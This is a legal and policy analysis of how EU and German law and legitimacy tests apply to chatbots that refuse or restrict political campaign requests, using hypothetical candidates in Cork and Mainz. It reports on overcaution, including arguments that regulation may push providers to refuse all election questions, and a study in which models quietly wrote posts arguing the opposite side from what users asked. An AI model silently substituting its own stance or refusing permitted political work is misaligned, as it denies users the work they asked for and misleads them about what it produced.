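Article 17 would help the candidate if OpenAI closed their account. When a host suspends an account because the user's information breaks its terms, it must give the user a specific statement of reasons that includes the facts, the rule, any use of automation in the decision, and the ways to challenge it. OpenAI says only that it "may" email details after closing an account. If ChatGPT is a host, OpenAI must send the candidate in Cork this statement, provided that it has their contact details.

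A simple refusal probably doesn't trigger Article 17. The duty applies when a host restricts content that the user provided, or cuts off the service or the account. When ChatGPT declines to write a campaign email, it leaves the user's prompt in place and the account open.

Articles 20 and 21 apply only to online platforms, so ChatGPT's designation as a search engine doesn't make it subject to them. They may cover custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that paying users build with their own instructions and can share publicly. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that public custom GPTs meet the definition of a platform because any registered user can find them.

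Suppose the candidate builds a public GPT that answers voters' questions about flood defences, and OpenAI removes it under its ban on campaign chatbots. If Lorente and Gardhouse are right, the candidate would have at least six months to file a free complaint, and OpenAI couldn't leave the decision entirely to software. The candidate could then take the dispute to a certified outside body, but its ruling wouldn't bind OpenAI and could take 90 days, longer than most election campaigns.

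Large platforms have had trouble making such complaints easy to file. The European Commission obtained commitments from Meta to make the complaint systems on Facebook and Instagram easily accessible (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* directs users in the EU to an AI chat interface for general contact.

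If the candidate posts Grok's cartoon of an opponent on X and X later removes it, the candidate can demand reasons and complain. The candidate probably can't do either if Grok refuses to draw the opponent.

### Risks to elections

Articles 34 and 35 require the largest services to assess systemic risks, including negative effects on elections, civic discourse and fundamental rights, without waiting for individual complaints. These services must do so at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, a few months before the French presidential election.

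Wrong answers about voting are an obvious risk to assess. In the June 2026 audit of American election information, every model did worse in Spanish than in English. If ChatGPT gave less accurate voting information in Irish or Maltese than in English, OpenAI would have to consider the effect on elections in Ireland or Malta. Vermeulen and Lemoine add that the assessment should cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources.

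The assessment should also cover excessive refusals, because freedom of expression is one of the rights at stake. OpenAI would have to examine whether ChatGPT refuses legitimate political requests as well as whether it helps people deceive voters. This could eventually help the candidate if OpenAI changed the model, but it wouldn't entitle the candidate to an answer.

The Commission issued guidelines on election risks in March 2024. They recommend that services label or watermark AI-generated content, test their AI systems before elections, and warn users about possible errors. They also recommend that chatbots rely on trustworthy sources where possible and direct voters to official information. The guidelines aren't binding, but a company that chooses other measures may have to show the Commission that those measures are equally effective. The guidelines cover very large services, so they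 will apply to ChatGPT once the new duties start. To follow them, OpenAI would need European equivalents of the voting information it gives Americans.

OpenAI has few examples to follow. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* points out that AI systems change quickly through model updates and new features, and that guidance on assessing them under the DSA is scarce. Outsiders may also have to wait for the results. The first very large services had to comply from August 2023, but most published their risk reports in late November 2024 because the DSA lets services wait for the audit before publishing. On the same timetable, OpenAI's first report would appear in spring 2028.

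The Commission has already raised election risks with other companies. In May 2024 it demanded information from Microsoft about Bing, partly out of concern that the search engine's AI features could mislead voters. In December 2024 it opened proceedings against TikTok over its handling of election risks, after the first round of Romania's presidential election.

### The Grok investigation

The main DSA case about a chatbot is the investigation into Grok on X, which the European Commission opened on January 26, 2026 after people used Grok to make sexualised images of real people. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to people's physical and mental well-being among the risks at issue, but doesn't mention elections. The Commission is also examining whether X should have sent it a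 risk assessment before deploying Grok's features.

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X had produced three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok as a potential risk. If a platform can leave its chatbot out of the assessment, it can also leave out the chatbot's false polling dates and voting advice. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. A decision that adopted this view would also strengthen the argument that OpenAI must assess ordinary chat.

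The case was still open in early December 2026, and the Commission's November list showed no preliminary findings about Grok. Such cases can take years, and the DSA sets no legal deadline for concluding them. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that the Commission fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million for failing to assess the risks of illegal products, two years after designating it.

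### Researchers' access

Article 40 could provide the evidence on political refusals that users and regulators lack. Vetted researchers can request data from the largest services to study systemic risks and check whether the companies' measures against them are adequate. A team could ask OpenAI how often ChatGPT refuses requests about elections in each language and country, and how often OpenAI reverses suspensions for campaigning. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the research group AlgorithmWatch is already using Article 40 to study whether Google's AI summaries reduce visits to news sites.

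Researchers who have not been vetted have a narrower right, which covers only data that is publicly accessible on the service's interface. This right is useful on X, where many of Grok's replies are public, but less so for ChatGPT, where most conversations are private.

Access has been slow in practice. PPC Land reports that German authorities had received eight applications for vetted access by the end of 2025 and that applicants withdrew six. OpenAI can also invoke confidentiality and trade secrets. A request for conversations about politics would also raise serious privacy questions.

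### The AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems and models directly, so it applies whether or not a provider's chatbot counts as a platform or a search engine. Since February 2, 2025, it has banned systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if those techniques impair people's ability to make informed decisions and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that truthfully argues for the Cork candidate and says it is an AI is very unlikely to be banned, even if it is highly persuasive. A chatbot that poses as a doctor and tells elderly voters that polling stations are spreading a disease might be banned.

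Transparency duties have applied since August 2, 2026. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, and must mark synthetic output so that machines can detect it. Systems already on the market got a few extra months to comply with the marking rule. Campaigns that use AI to make realistic fakes must disclose that the material is artificial. For evident satire, a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work is enough, which protects political cartoonists more clearly than any of the usage policies does. AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest also needs a label, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. If the candidate's staff check the 5,000 emails and the candidate takes editorial responsibility for them, the campaign probably doesn't need to label the text.

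The AI Act's most relevant provision for campaigns hasn't taken effect. It classifies systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote as high-risk. Their providers will need risk management, technical documentation and human oversight, among other things. The EU postponed the start date from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The category excludes tools whose output voters don't see directly, such as software for organising a campaign or planning canvassing routes. It would probably include a campaign chatbot that voters use.

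Usage policies may affect who carries these duties. The classification depends on the provider's intended purpose, as shown by its instructions and statements. OpenAI can cite its ban on campaigning as evidence that it doesn't intend ChatGPT to influence votes. A firm that turns a general model into a campaign chatbot despite such a ban can itself legally become the provider. The Act therefore gives companies a reason to write broad political bans even if they don't plan to enforce them strictly. Anthropic allows campaign chatbots that disclose they are AI, so it has given up some of the protection a broad ban offers.

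Makers of the most capable general models have separate duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. Companies may sign the EU's 2025 code of practice to help show that they comply. The code lists "harmful manipulation" among the risks to examine, including large-scale persuasion that could undermine democratic processes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks can apply to Claude despite its smaller European audience, because it depends on the model's capabilities rather than its number of monthly users.

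### Political advertising

The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied since October 10, 2025. It covers messages by or for political actors and messages designed to influence a vote or legislation, including work that campaigns do in-house. Political ads must carry a label and identify who paid for them. A campaign may use personal data to target people with online political ads only if it collected the data from them and they explicitly consented to that use. It may not profile them using sensitive data such as political opinions, religion or ethnic origin.

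In Cork, the regulation therefore restricts a practice that Anthropic stopped prohibiting in November 2026. The candidate can't use a purchased file of guesses about voters' beliefs to target the 5,000 emails, whichever model writes them. The rules are looser for party newsletters to members and subscribers. The consent rule addresses the privacy objection to targeting but still lets a campaign write to people who asked to hear from it.

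Most of the regulation's duties fall on sponsors, publishers and companies that provide advertising services, so it doesn't obviously apply to a chatbot that helps draft an ad. But it also covers the "preparation" of political ads, and a provider that sells a tool specifically for making them would be more likely to be covered than one that offers a general assistant.

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in Europe in August 2026, but most of these rules have not applied to it because it bans political ads. The DSA will also require it to publish a searchable archive of its ads, which outsiders can use to check whether any political ads ran despite the ban.

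### Gaps and over-restriction

Critics disagree about whether the EU's rules demand too little of chatbots or give companies too many reasons to silence people.

The first criticism is strong for refusals. The DSA gives detailed rights to someone whose post is removed, but almost none to someone whose request a model declines. Barata warned that labelling chatbots as search engines would itself complicate compliance and the interpretation of the DSA, so he would not simply apply that label to all of them. Lorente and Gardhouse prefer to stretch the existing categories so that services with similar effects don't face different duties merely because they work differently inside. Their approach would bring more chatbots under supervision, but the candidate still wouldn't learn from a risk assessment why ChatGPT refused to help with a leaflet.

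Vergnolle is more concerned about enforcement than about missing rules. She argues that if the Commission can't secure meaningful consequences for child abuse images, which are plainly illegal, it will struggle with more contested harms such as disinformation. She also notes that the US government is pressing the EU to scale back DSA enforcement.

The second criticism is that the DSA may give companies an incentive to refuse too much. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the DSA. A false polling date that spreads to thousands of voters is an easy case to explain, while a thousand refusals to write speeches leave much less evidence. A cautious lawyer might therefore see refusing all election questions as the cheapest way to reduce risk, even though the DSA also directs companies to protect free expression.

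Political advertising provides the best evidence that this can happen. Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU in autumn 2025 and blamed a new regulation meant to make those ads transparent. A small campaign in Cork, for example, lost two of the main places to buy ads.

The evidence for chatbots is weaker. Google first blocked election questions in preparation for an American election, and OpenAI banned campaigning before ChatGPT was designated, so both companies were willing to restrict political use without the DSA forcing them to. A better test will be possible after January 2027. Researchers could send ChatGPT the same political requests from Cork and Chicago before and after the new duties begin. If refusals rose only in Cork, that would be good evidence that EU law was making the model more cautious.

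## What did Germany's platform law change, and does it reach chatbots?

In 2017, five years before the EU adopted the DSA, Germany passed the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), a law on how social networks delete posts. It covered only illegal posts and never applied to chatbots. Two 2021 court judgments about Facebook's own rules matter more to someone in a dispute with an AI provider.

### Deadlines and fines

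The NetzDG, the Bundestag's *Act improving law enforcement on social networks* (2017), took full effect on January 1, 2018. It applied to commercial platforms that had at least two million registered users in Germany and let users share content with each other or the public. It exempted platforms that publish their own journalism and services meant for individual communication. According to The Future of Free Speech (2023), the regulator later decided that messaging apps with large groups also counted as social networks, and it penalised Telegram. The Act would not have covered an ordinary ChatGPT conversation, because the user isn't sharing anything with other users.

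After a complaint, a network had 24 hours to remove "clearly illegal" content and generally seven days to deal with the rest (Library of Congress, 2017). Content was illegal if it broke one of 22 provisions of the criminal code, including those on insult, defamation and incitement to hatred. In hard cases the network could hand the decision to a recognised self-regulation body and accept its ruling. Networks that received more than 100 complaints a year also had to publish a report every six months on how they handled them.

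The Act set fines of up to €5 million, but general German rules on fines raised the maximum for companies to €50 million. One wrong decision wasn't enough for a fine. ITIF's *Germany's Content Moderation Regulation* (2025) describes the fines as a penalty for systematic failures, although it wrongly treats the Act as still in force.

A network could therefore be fined for leaving illegal posts up but not for deleting lawful ones. Human Rights Watch warned in February 2018 that the Act "turns private companies into overzealous censors", in a statement republished by Hiiraan Online (2018). The group also objected that users had no right of appeal. Parliament added an internal appeals procedure in 2021.

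### Did the Act cause over-removal?

According to their first reports, the networks left up most of the posts that users complained about. In the first half of 2018, users reported 1,704 posts to Facebook under the Act, and Facebook removed 362 of them, or 21%. YouTube removed about 27% of roughly 215,000 reported items, and Twitter about 11% of roughly 265,000. These rates don't show how many of the deleted posts were lawful. Facebook's count was also too low, and in 2019 the Federal Office of Justice fined the company €2 million for an incomplete report.

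Facebook removed far more under its own rules than under the Act. It checked each reported post against its community standards first, and against German criminal law only if the post passed. In the first three months of 2018 it acted on about 2.5 million pieces of hate speech worldwide. Even if only 1% came from Germany, that would be 25,000 in three months, compared with 362 in six months under the Act.

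The Act may have caused some of those removals indirectly. A company that fears fines can tighten its own rules, and the resulting deletions don't appear in the statistics on the Act. Nobody can observe what Facebook would have deleted without the law, so the size of this effect is unknown.

In a related 2024 study, The Future of Free Speech examined deleted comments from German Facebook pages and YouTube channels. It judged 99.7% of the Facebook comments and 98.9% of the YouTube comments lawful, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the platform, the page's owner or the commenter had deleted a comment. That makes the study weak evidence that the NetzDG was the reason for the deletions, though it is still good evidence that most deleted comments are lawful.

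For most users, then, Facebook's terms decided what they could say on Facebook, and the criminal code mattered only at the margins.

### The replacement in 2024

The DSA has applied in full since February 17, 2024, and displaced the NetzDG. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, welcomed the end of what it called a botched law but complained that Germany had missed the deadline for its own implementing act. The Bundestag passed that act, the Digitale-Dienste-Gesetz, on March 21, and it took effect on May 14. The NetzDG's fixed deadlines of 24 hours and seven days disappeared because the DSA has no fixed deadlines.

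The Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which also regulates telecoms and energy, became Germany's coordinator for digital services and can impose fines for systematic violations (Bundesnetzagentur, 2024). The European Commission supervises the largest services. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024), the German agency is responsible for smaller services that have an establishment or legal representative in Germany, and for some from outside the EU that have neither.

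Under this division, the German agency has little to decide about the main chatbots. The Commission supervises ChatGPT as a very large search engine. Anthropic deals with European customers through an Irish company, so the German agency would probably have to forward a complaint about Claude to Ireland.

### The Facebook judgments of July 2021

The NetzDG put few limits on the networks' own rules, but ordinary contract law did restrict them. On July 29, 2021, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, decided two cases brought by users after Facebook deleted their posts about migrants as hate speech and suspended their accounts. The posts weren't criminal, but Busvine (2021) reported for Reuters that one user's comments "evidently violated" Facebook's standards.

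The court first held that German law applied because Facebook's terms specified the law of the user's home country. In *Hassredevorwurf* (2021), one of the two judgments, the BGH added that German law would have applied even without that clause because the user was a consumer.

It then reviewed Facebook's rules as standard terms, which a company writes in advance and doesn't negotiate. Under the German Civil Code, any such term, including a gym's cancellation clause, is void if it unreasonably disadvantages the other side, contrary to good faith.

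The court turned to the constitution to decide what was unreasonable. Fundamental rights bind the German state directly, but courts must also interpret private law in light of them, a doctrine called indirect effect that dates from the *Lüth* case of 1958. Erich Lüth, a Hamburg official, had called for a boycott of a film by Veit Harlan, who had made propaganda films for the Nazis, and a civil court ordered Lüth to stop. The Constitutional Court overturned the order because the civil court hadn't given enough weight to his freedom of expression. In the Facebook cases, the doctrine required the court to weigh the users' freedom of expression against Facebook's freedom to run its business.

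Some lower courts had given almost all the weight to users' interests. CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law, describes a ruling that treated Facebook as a "public marketplace" where the company couldn't delete any permissible opinion. The Federal Court of Justice, however, held that Facebook may set objective, verifiable standards stricter than the law, and may delete posts and suspend accounts to enforce them, as long as it has an objective reason and doesn't act arbitrarily.

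In return, Facebook had to commit itself to a fair procedure. It had to tell users before suspending them, inform them of a deletion at least afterwards, give the reason, let them respond, and then decide again (Etteldorf, 2021, *Federal Supreme Court finds Facebook terms of use ineffective*). The Constitutional Court had imposed similar duties in 2018 on football clubs that ban fans from stadiums.

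Facebook's terms of April 2018 promised none of this, so the clauses on deletion and suspension were void. Facebook therefore had no contractual right to remove the posts and had to restore them. The users won because of the missing procedure, however offensive their posts were. Strictly, the court found a defect in a contract, which Facebook could repair by rewriting its terms, although the full headline of the UK Human Rights Blog's *Germany’s federal court declares Facebook’s hate speech curbs to be in breach* (2021) also mentions citizens' constitutional rights.

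Lutzi (2021), in *Plattformregulierung durch AGB-Kontrolle?*, wrote that the decision had finally brought the review of standard terms out of the shadow of the NetzDG. That review has an advantage for AI users because it requires only a contract with standard terms, whether or not the service falls into a regulated category such as social networks or search engines.

### A suspended account in Mainz

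Suppose the council candidate is running in Mainz. They use their personal ChatGPT account to write a leaflet for 3,000 households, and OpenAI suspends the account because it treats the leaflet as scaled campaign messaging.

German law would probably govern the contract, because an unpaid candidate with a personal account is likely to count as a consumer. A political party that buys a business account isn't a consumer, so a foreign law chosen by OpenAI might govern its contract.

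The candidate could first argue that the leaflet broke no valid rule. German courts interpret unclear standard terms against the company that wrote them, and OpenAI hasn't said when messaging becomes "scaled". The definition is also in a help-centre article that OpenAI overwrites, so the candidate could dispute whether the current wording ever became part of the contract. In April 2021 the Federal Court of Justice struck down a bank's clause that treated customers' silence as consent to almost any new term. Clauses under which users accept new terms by continuing to use a chatbot raise a similar problem.

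If OpenAI's ban is part of the contract, the restriction itself would probably be valid. A provider may forbid more than the law does, and OpenAI can cite an objective reason, the risk of automated persuasion. The ban also applies to every party. A provider that suspended people only for writing leaflets for the Greens would find that much harder to defend.

OpenAI's terms are weakest on procedure. Facebook lost because it hadn't committed to informing its users and hearing their side. OpenAI accepts appeals, but it says only that it "may" email reasons, which is a weak commitment. Under the judgments, companies can suspend a user without a prior hearing only in narrow exceptions, which their terms must define. Stopping a network of fake accounts might qualify, but stopping one leaflet for a real candidate probably wouldn't.

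On this reasoning, a court could order OpenAI to reopen the account. This is a prediction, because no German appeals court appears to have applied the Facebook judgments to a chatbot account.

The comparison with Facebook is strong in some respects. ChatGPT is open to almost anyone, the company alone writes the terms, and a suspended user may lose access to months of stored work. But Facebook gave its users an audience, which affected how the court weighed their freedom of expression. ChatGPT hosts no public forum, and the Mainz candidate can still write and deliver the leaflet without it.

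The candidate could reply that the constitution also protects how people choose to communicate. Oster and Busch (2026), in *Integration von KI-Anwendungen in Suchmaschinen*, a legal opinion for Germany's state media authorities, explain that freedom of communication includes choosing the means that give a message its strongest effect, and that AI can be one of them. But they are describing protection from the state, which doesn't by itself oblige any particular AI provider to serve the candidate. I expect a court would give the argument some weight but not much.

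The difference also matters in urgent cases. In May 2019, shortly before the European elections, the Constitutional Court ordered Facebook to reopen the page of Der III. Weg, a far-right party, until the vote was over. The court didn't decide whether Facebook had broken the law. It compared the harm to each side and found that the party would suffer more if it couldn't reach voters during the campaign. A candidate without ChatGPT can still reach voters, so a court would have less reason to intervene before election day.

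### A refusal in the same account

If OpenAI leaves the account open but ChatGPT declines to write the leaflet, the Facebook judgments help much less. In 2021 the court struck down clauses that let Facebook take something away from its users, whereas a refusal takes nothing away. If the refusal comes from the model's training, there may also be no clause to strike down.

A written ban might also be hard to challenge. German courts don't normally review whether the main subject of a contract is fair, only whether the contract describes it clearly. OpenAI could argue that its ban on campaign messages just describes what the product does. But courts read this exemption from fairness review narrowly, and the candidate could answer that the chatbot is a general service and the list of forbidden uses restricts it.

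An order to write the leaflet would also affect OpenAI differently from the way an order to restore a post affected Facebook, which had to put back somebody else's words. Oster and Busch regard AI answers as normally the provider's own content and think providers can in principle rely on freedom of communication themselves. A German court would therefore hesitate to make OpenAI produce a political text, for reasons similar to those in the American cases.

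A paying user might have a more modest claim under consumer law. Since 2022 the Civil Code has required digital products to have the qualities buyers can reasonably expect, taking the seller's advertising into account. If a provider sold a chatbot as a tool for any writing task and the chatbot refused all political requests, the user could perhaps demand a price reduction or end the contract, though one refused leaflet probably wouldn't be enough.

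Oster and Busch think that the indirect effect of fundamental rights probably obliges AI providers to take some procedural precautions to protect those rights. Their example is a system for reporting hateful text generated by an AI search engine, which would protect the people attacked in that text. Users whose requests are refused need different protections, namely a statement of which rule led to the refusal and a way to have a person review it. The 2021 reasoning could be extended to require these, but no court has done so.

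### The State Media Treaty

Germany's 16 states, not the federal government, are responsible for media law, and they set common rules through the State Media Treaty. Since November 2020 the treaty has covered "media intermediaries", services that select and present other people's journalism without combining it into a publication of their own. Search engines and social networks are typical examples. The rules apply to intermediaries with more than a million monthly users in Germany.

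An intermediary must disclose the main criteria it uses to select and rank content. If it strongly influences how visible journalistic outlets are, it also may not discriminate against them. An intermediary discriminates if it systematically departs from its published criteria without an objective reason, or if its criteria unfairly hinder certain outlets.

These rules apply to only part of a chatbot's output. If a voter asks ChatGPT how the parties in Mainz differ on housing, Oster and Busch would regard the answer as OpenAI's own content, which the rules for intermediaries don't cover. The links below the answer lead to other people's content, so the rules do in principle apply to them. A Mainz newspaper could complain if ChatGPT systematically left it out of the links. A candidate would have no such claim if ChatGPT left them out of the answer or refused to write them a leaflet, because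 the treaty protects journalistic outlets.

Oster and Busch treat AI answers as the provider's own content, so they also thought that designating ChatGPT under the DSA would be open to legal challenge. They saw arguments for designation too, including that lawmakers in 2022 would probably have covered AI search if they had foreseen it. The Commission designated ChatGPT after they wrote.

### German rulings on chatbot answers

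German courts have mostly dealt with cases in which an AI described someone falsely. In May 2026 a Munich regional court held in preliminary proceedings that Google's AI search summaries are Google's own statements. A regional court in Kiel had earlier rejected a company's defence that it played no part in a false, automatically generated statement about a business. The court held the company responsible because it had deliberately chosen to answer queries with AI.

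In a case closer to politics, Hamburg's regional court issued an injunction against xAI in September 2025 after Grok falsely claimed that Campact, a left-leaning campaign group, received tax money.

A 2013 ruling may limit this liability. The Federal Court of Justice decided that Google's autocomplete suggestions were Google's own content, but that Google normally had to check them only after someone reported a violation. Oster and Busch think the same approach could work for AI search, although only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the question. If that court adopted the approach, OpenAI wouldn't have to check every answer about a Mainz candidate in advance, but would have to act once the candidate reported a false one.

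A duty to act once someone complains is probably also better for voters than strict liability, because it gives providers less reason to refuse all questions about local politicians.

### Plans for a new category

Several German bodies want rules specific to AI answers. die medienanstalten (2026), the association of state media authorities, recommends considering a separate legal category for AI-generated content and names ChatGPT and Gemini. Oster and Busch propose a category that would require providers to cite and link to sources, disclose how the system selects them, and treat journalistic outlets without discrimination. Their main concern is that AI answers keep readers away from the news sites that supply the information. None of these duties would require a provider to explain to a user why its chatbot had refused a request.

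The states are already reforming the treaty in two parts. According to a paper before the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, the city-state's parliament, the first part mainly carries out EU law. It defines the state media authorities' tasks under the EU's rules on AI and on political advertising, so the Mainz candidate may have to deal with those authorities over labels on campaign ads.

According to the Landesregierung Nordrhein-Westfalen, the states want the second part to go further and address AI services as relevant to the media and to public opinion, and taz's *Staatsvertrag zu KI-Plattformen* (2026) reported the same aim in September. In October 2025, the Rundfunkkommission der Länder (2025), through which the states coordinate media policy, named generative AI as one reason for reform.

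The consultation draft that followed is mostly about feeds, according to Menschen Machen Medien's *Neue Regeln für große Plattformen* (2026). Platforms such as Instagram, TikTok and YouTube would have to recommend outlets that invest in news and similar content at least every fifth time. The states haven't settled the exact quota, and users could switch the feature off. A chatbot that answers one question at a time has no feed, so a quota like this wouldn't fit it without changes.

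## Are rules made this way legitimate?

American, EU and German law all probably let OpenAI ban bulk campaign email. A lawful rule can still lack legitimacy if the people subject to it have no good reason to accept the company's authority to make it or the way the company applies it. Lawyers have two established tests for government rules. One, from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, mostly concerns a rule's form. The other, from human rights law, also covers its substance.

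### Fuller's eight requirements

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), Fuller imagined a king called Rex who tries to give his country good laws and fails in eight ways. He keeps his code secret, for example, and later changes it so often that nobody can keep up. Each failure matches a requirement. Rules should be general, public, prospective, clear, consistent, stable and possible to follow, and officials should apply them as written. Fuller thought a country that failed completely on any one of these had no legal system, and that lesser failures were a matter of degree.

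The table applies the requirements to OpenAI's ban on scaled campaign messaging.

| Requirement | OpenAI's ban |
|---|---|
| General | Mostly met: it covers all users, but OpenAI can exempt chosen partners |
| Public | Met, although the detail is in a help-centre article |
| Prospective | Unclear: the article has no effective date |
| Clear | Partly met: the article lists emails but gives no threshold for "scaled" |
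| Consistent | Partly met: the main policy bans all "political campaigning" |
| Possible to follow | Met for candidates, harder for some operators |
| Stable | Partly met: OpenAI has reworded the rule several times since 2023 |
| Applied as written | Unknown: early tests suggested it wasn't |

The ban is more general than it used to be. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies*, the 2023 version made an exception for "grassroots advocacy campaigns", which allowed some advocacy groups to do things that were forbidden to candidates.

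The core of the ban is also clear. Campaign emails come first in OpenAI's list of prohibited examples, so the council candidate with 5,000 of them can't claim not to have known they were banned. But the article adds that advocacy "may be direct or implied". If the candidate sends 800 residents a newsletter about having fought for a flood wall, it arguably implies that the candidate deserves their votes, even though it contains no request for them. The candidate can't rely on newsletters being missing from the list, because OpenAI calls its examples non-exhaustive.

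The inconsistency between a broad ban and a narrow reading dates back to at least 2023. That year Kim Malfacini, who helped write OpenAI's rules, told the *New York Times* that campaigns could use its tools and that the company was trying to stop "scaled use". OpenAI reworded its policy after the newspaper contacted it. A user then complained on the company's forum, in *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*, that a separate OpenAI policy on sharing and publication still seemed to ban all campaign content.

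The candidate can easily obey the ban by writing the emails without ChatGPT. Obeying is harder for a firm that sells a general email writer running on OpenAI's model. The firm must stop its customers from campaigning with it, but may not be able to tell a campaign's newsletter from a gardening club's without reading both.

OpenAI has reworded the ban several times since 2023. Two saved copies of its help-centre article are almost identical, but the article doesn't list changes, so a user can't tell from it how long the current wording has applied.

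The ban is weakest on the last requirement. *Washington Post* reporters in 2023 and the Mozilla Foundation in 2024 both easily got ChatGPT to produce forbidden campaign material. Nobody seems to have published a newer test. OpenAI did shut down Dean.Bot, which had a public web address. If the company mostly catches people who campaign openly, the rule burdens them more than people who hide their use of ChatGPT.

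The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that a government could satisfy all eight of Fuller's requirements and still do great evil. A ban on criticising the governor, for example, could be general, public, clear and consistently enforced. Looking like law can even make such a rule easier to accept. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, cites research in China which found that people saw policies, including online censorship, as more legitimate when they took legal form, even without independent courts or guaranteed rights.

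### The Article 19 test

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty of 1966, protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds. Under Article 19(3), a state may restrict that freedom only if the restriction passes a test with four parts:

- Legality: the law is precise enough for people to know what they may do, and it doesn't give officials unlimited discretion.
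- Legitimate aim: the restriction protects the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals.
- Necessity: the state needs the restriction to achieve that aim, and no milder measure would work.
- Proportionality: the benefit justifies the loss of speech.

The Covenant is a treaty that binds states, so OpenAI can't violate it. But under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies have a responsibility to respect internationally recognised human rights, including those in the Covenant. They should find out how their business affects those rights, prevent or reduce any harm, and give people a way to complain. The principles aren't a treaty, and nobody can sue OpenAI for ignoring them.

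A former UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression proposed that internet companies use human rights standards to guide content moderation. *Generative AI Developers Should Commit to Free Speech and Access to Information* (Calvet-Bademunt, 2024) extends the proposal to AI providers and notes that Google and Anthropic have both described human rights as important to their business. In the November 2025 version of OpenAI's usage policies, the sentence that banned political campaigning also forbade people to use OpenAI's services to interfere with others' "exercise of human rights".

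Legality has to be adapted here, because a company's policy isn't a law. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama took it to require clear and specific rules when they applied the test to six chatbots' policies from January 2024. They found all the rules on disinformation, misinformation and hate speech too vague. Experts had advised companies to define such terms and explain what harm the banned content might do. OpenAI's campaigning rule is clearer than those policies because it has a definition and examples. But it still leaves OpenAI too much discretion, since the company decides what counts as "scaled" and which partners to exempt.

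The aim is harder to defend as OpenAI states it. The company wants to give society time to adapt, and its election statement adds that norms for political uses of AI are still taking shape. Neither reason is on Article 19's list. OpenAI could restate its aim as protecting the rights of others, because the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, holds that voters should be able to form opinions free of manipulative interference. That argument works well for fake endorsements but less well for a truthful email that openly comes from a candidate.

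The ban on emails probably fails the test of necessity. Personalised wording added little persuasive power in the experiments, and a milder rule is available, such as Anthropic's current policy of allowing these messages if they disclose the use of AI. Anthropic also found that its own blanket ban had hindered legitimate work. If disclosed AI emails do no visible damage in the next few elections, OpenAI's case for the ban will weaken further. The ban on public campaign chatbots has better support, since conversations were more persuasive, though a rule on accuracy would be milder there too.

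A government that adopted OpenAI's rule would struggle to show that it was proportionate. General Comment 34 (2011), the Human Rights Committee's guidance on Article 19, lists restrictions that had concerned the Committee, including limits on the number and type of written materials that campaigns may distribute. A statutory cap on AI-written campaign email looks much like such a limit.

OpenAI's ban restricts the candidate, who can still send the emails without ChatGPT's help, much less than a state's ban would. It also sensibly targets distribution. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama point out that a chatbot's answer, unlike a social media post, doesn't automatically reach the public, and they think this makes strict rules on chatbots harder to justify. OpenAI mostly leaves private drafting alone and intervenes when the text is going to thousands of people.

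The email ban would therefore probably be illegitimate as a law, but it is defensible as one company's rule if the candidate has other practical ways to write the emails.

### A rule against deception, and no rule at all

Anthropic's rules on deception more easily meet the requirement of a legitimate aim. A false polling date interferes directly with the right to vote, and hardly any measure milder than a ban would prevent that. The clause on misleading claims about candidates and policies is more doubtful. Calvet-Bademunt explains that human rights standards generally protect misinformation unless there is a strong reason to restrict it, such as foreign interference in an election. A slanted account of a rival's tax plan is the kind of speech those standards protect, but Anthropic bans it if someone at the company considers it misleading.

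A provider with no election clause may still have a model that restricts what users can write about elections. Such a restriction fails nearly all of Fuller's requirements, because users can't read it, predict it or check whether the company applies it equally. If the model writes what people ask for, as Grok mostly does, there is no restriction to test against those requirements.

Such restrictions can be subtler than refusals. Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University measured one kind in a chapter of the 2025 study by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues. They used news headlines to generate opinion questions, then asked models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to write social media posts answering yes and posts answering no. The models never refused, but they sometimes argued the opposite side. Across 19 issues, when asked for a post answering no, each model wrote one answering yes 22%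 of the time. When asked for a yes, OpenAI's model answered no 11% of the time and DeepSeek's did so 13% of the time.

Some of these switches may be mistakes by the models or by GPT-4o, which the researchers used to classify the posts. But the rates varied by subject. OpenAI's model resisted arguing against free speech principles, and DeepSeek's resisted claiming that China was destabilising the Middle East. A candidate who asks for a post against a ballot measure will notice if they get one in favour, but a weaker version of the argument they wanted is much harder to spot.

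### Judging the system instead of the case

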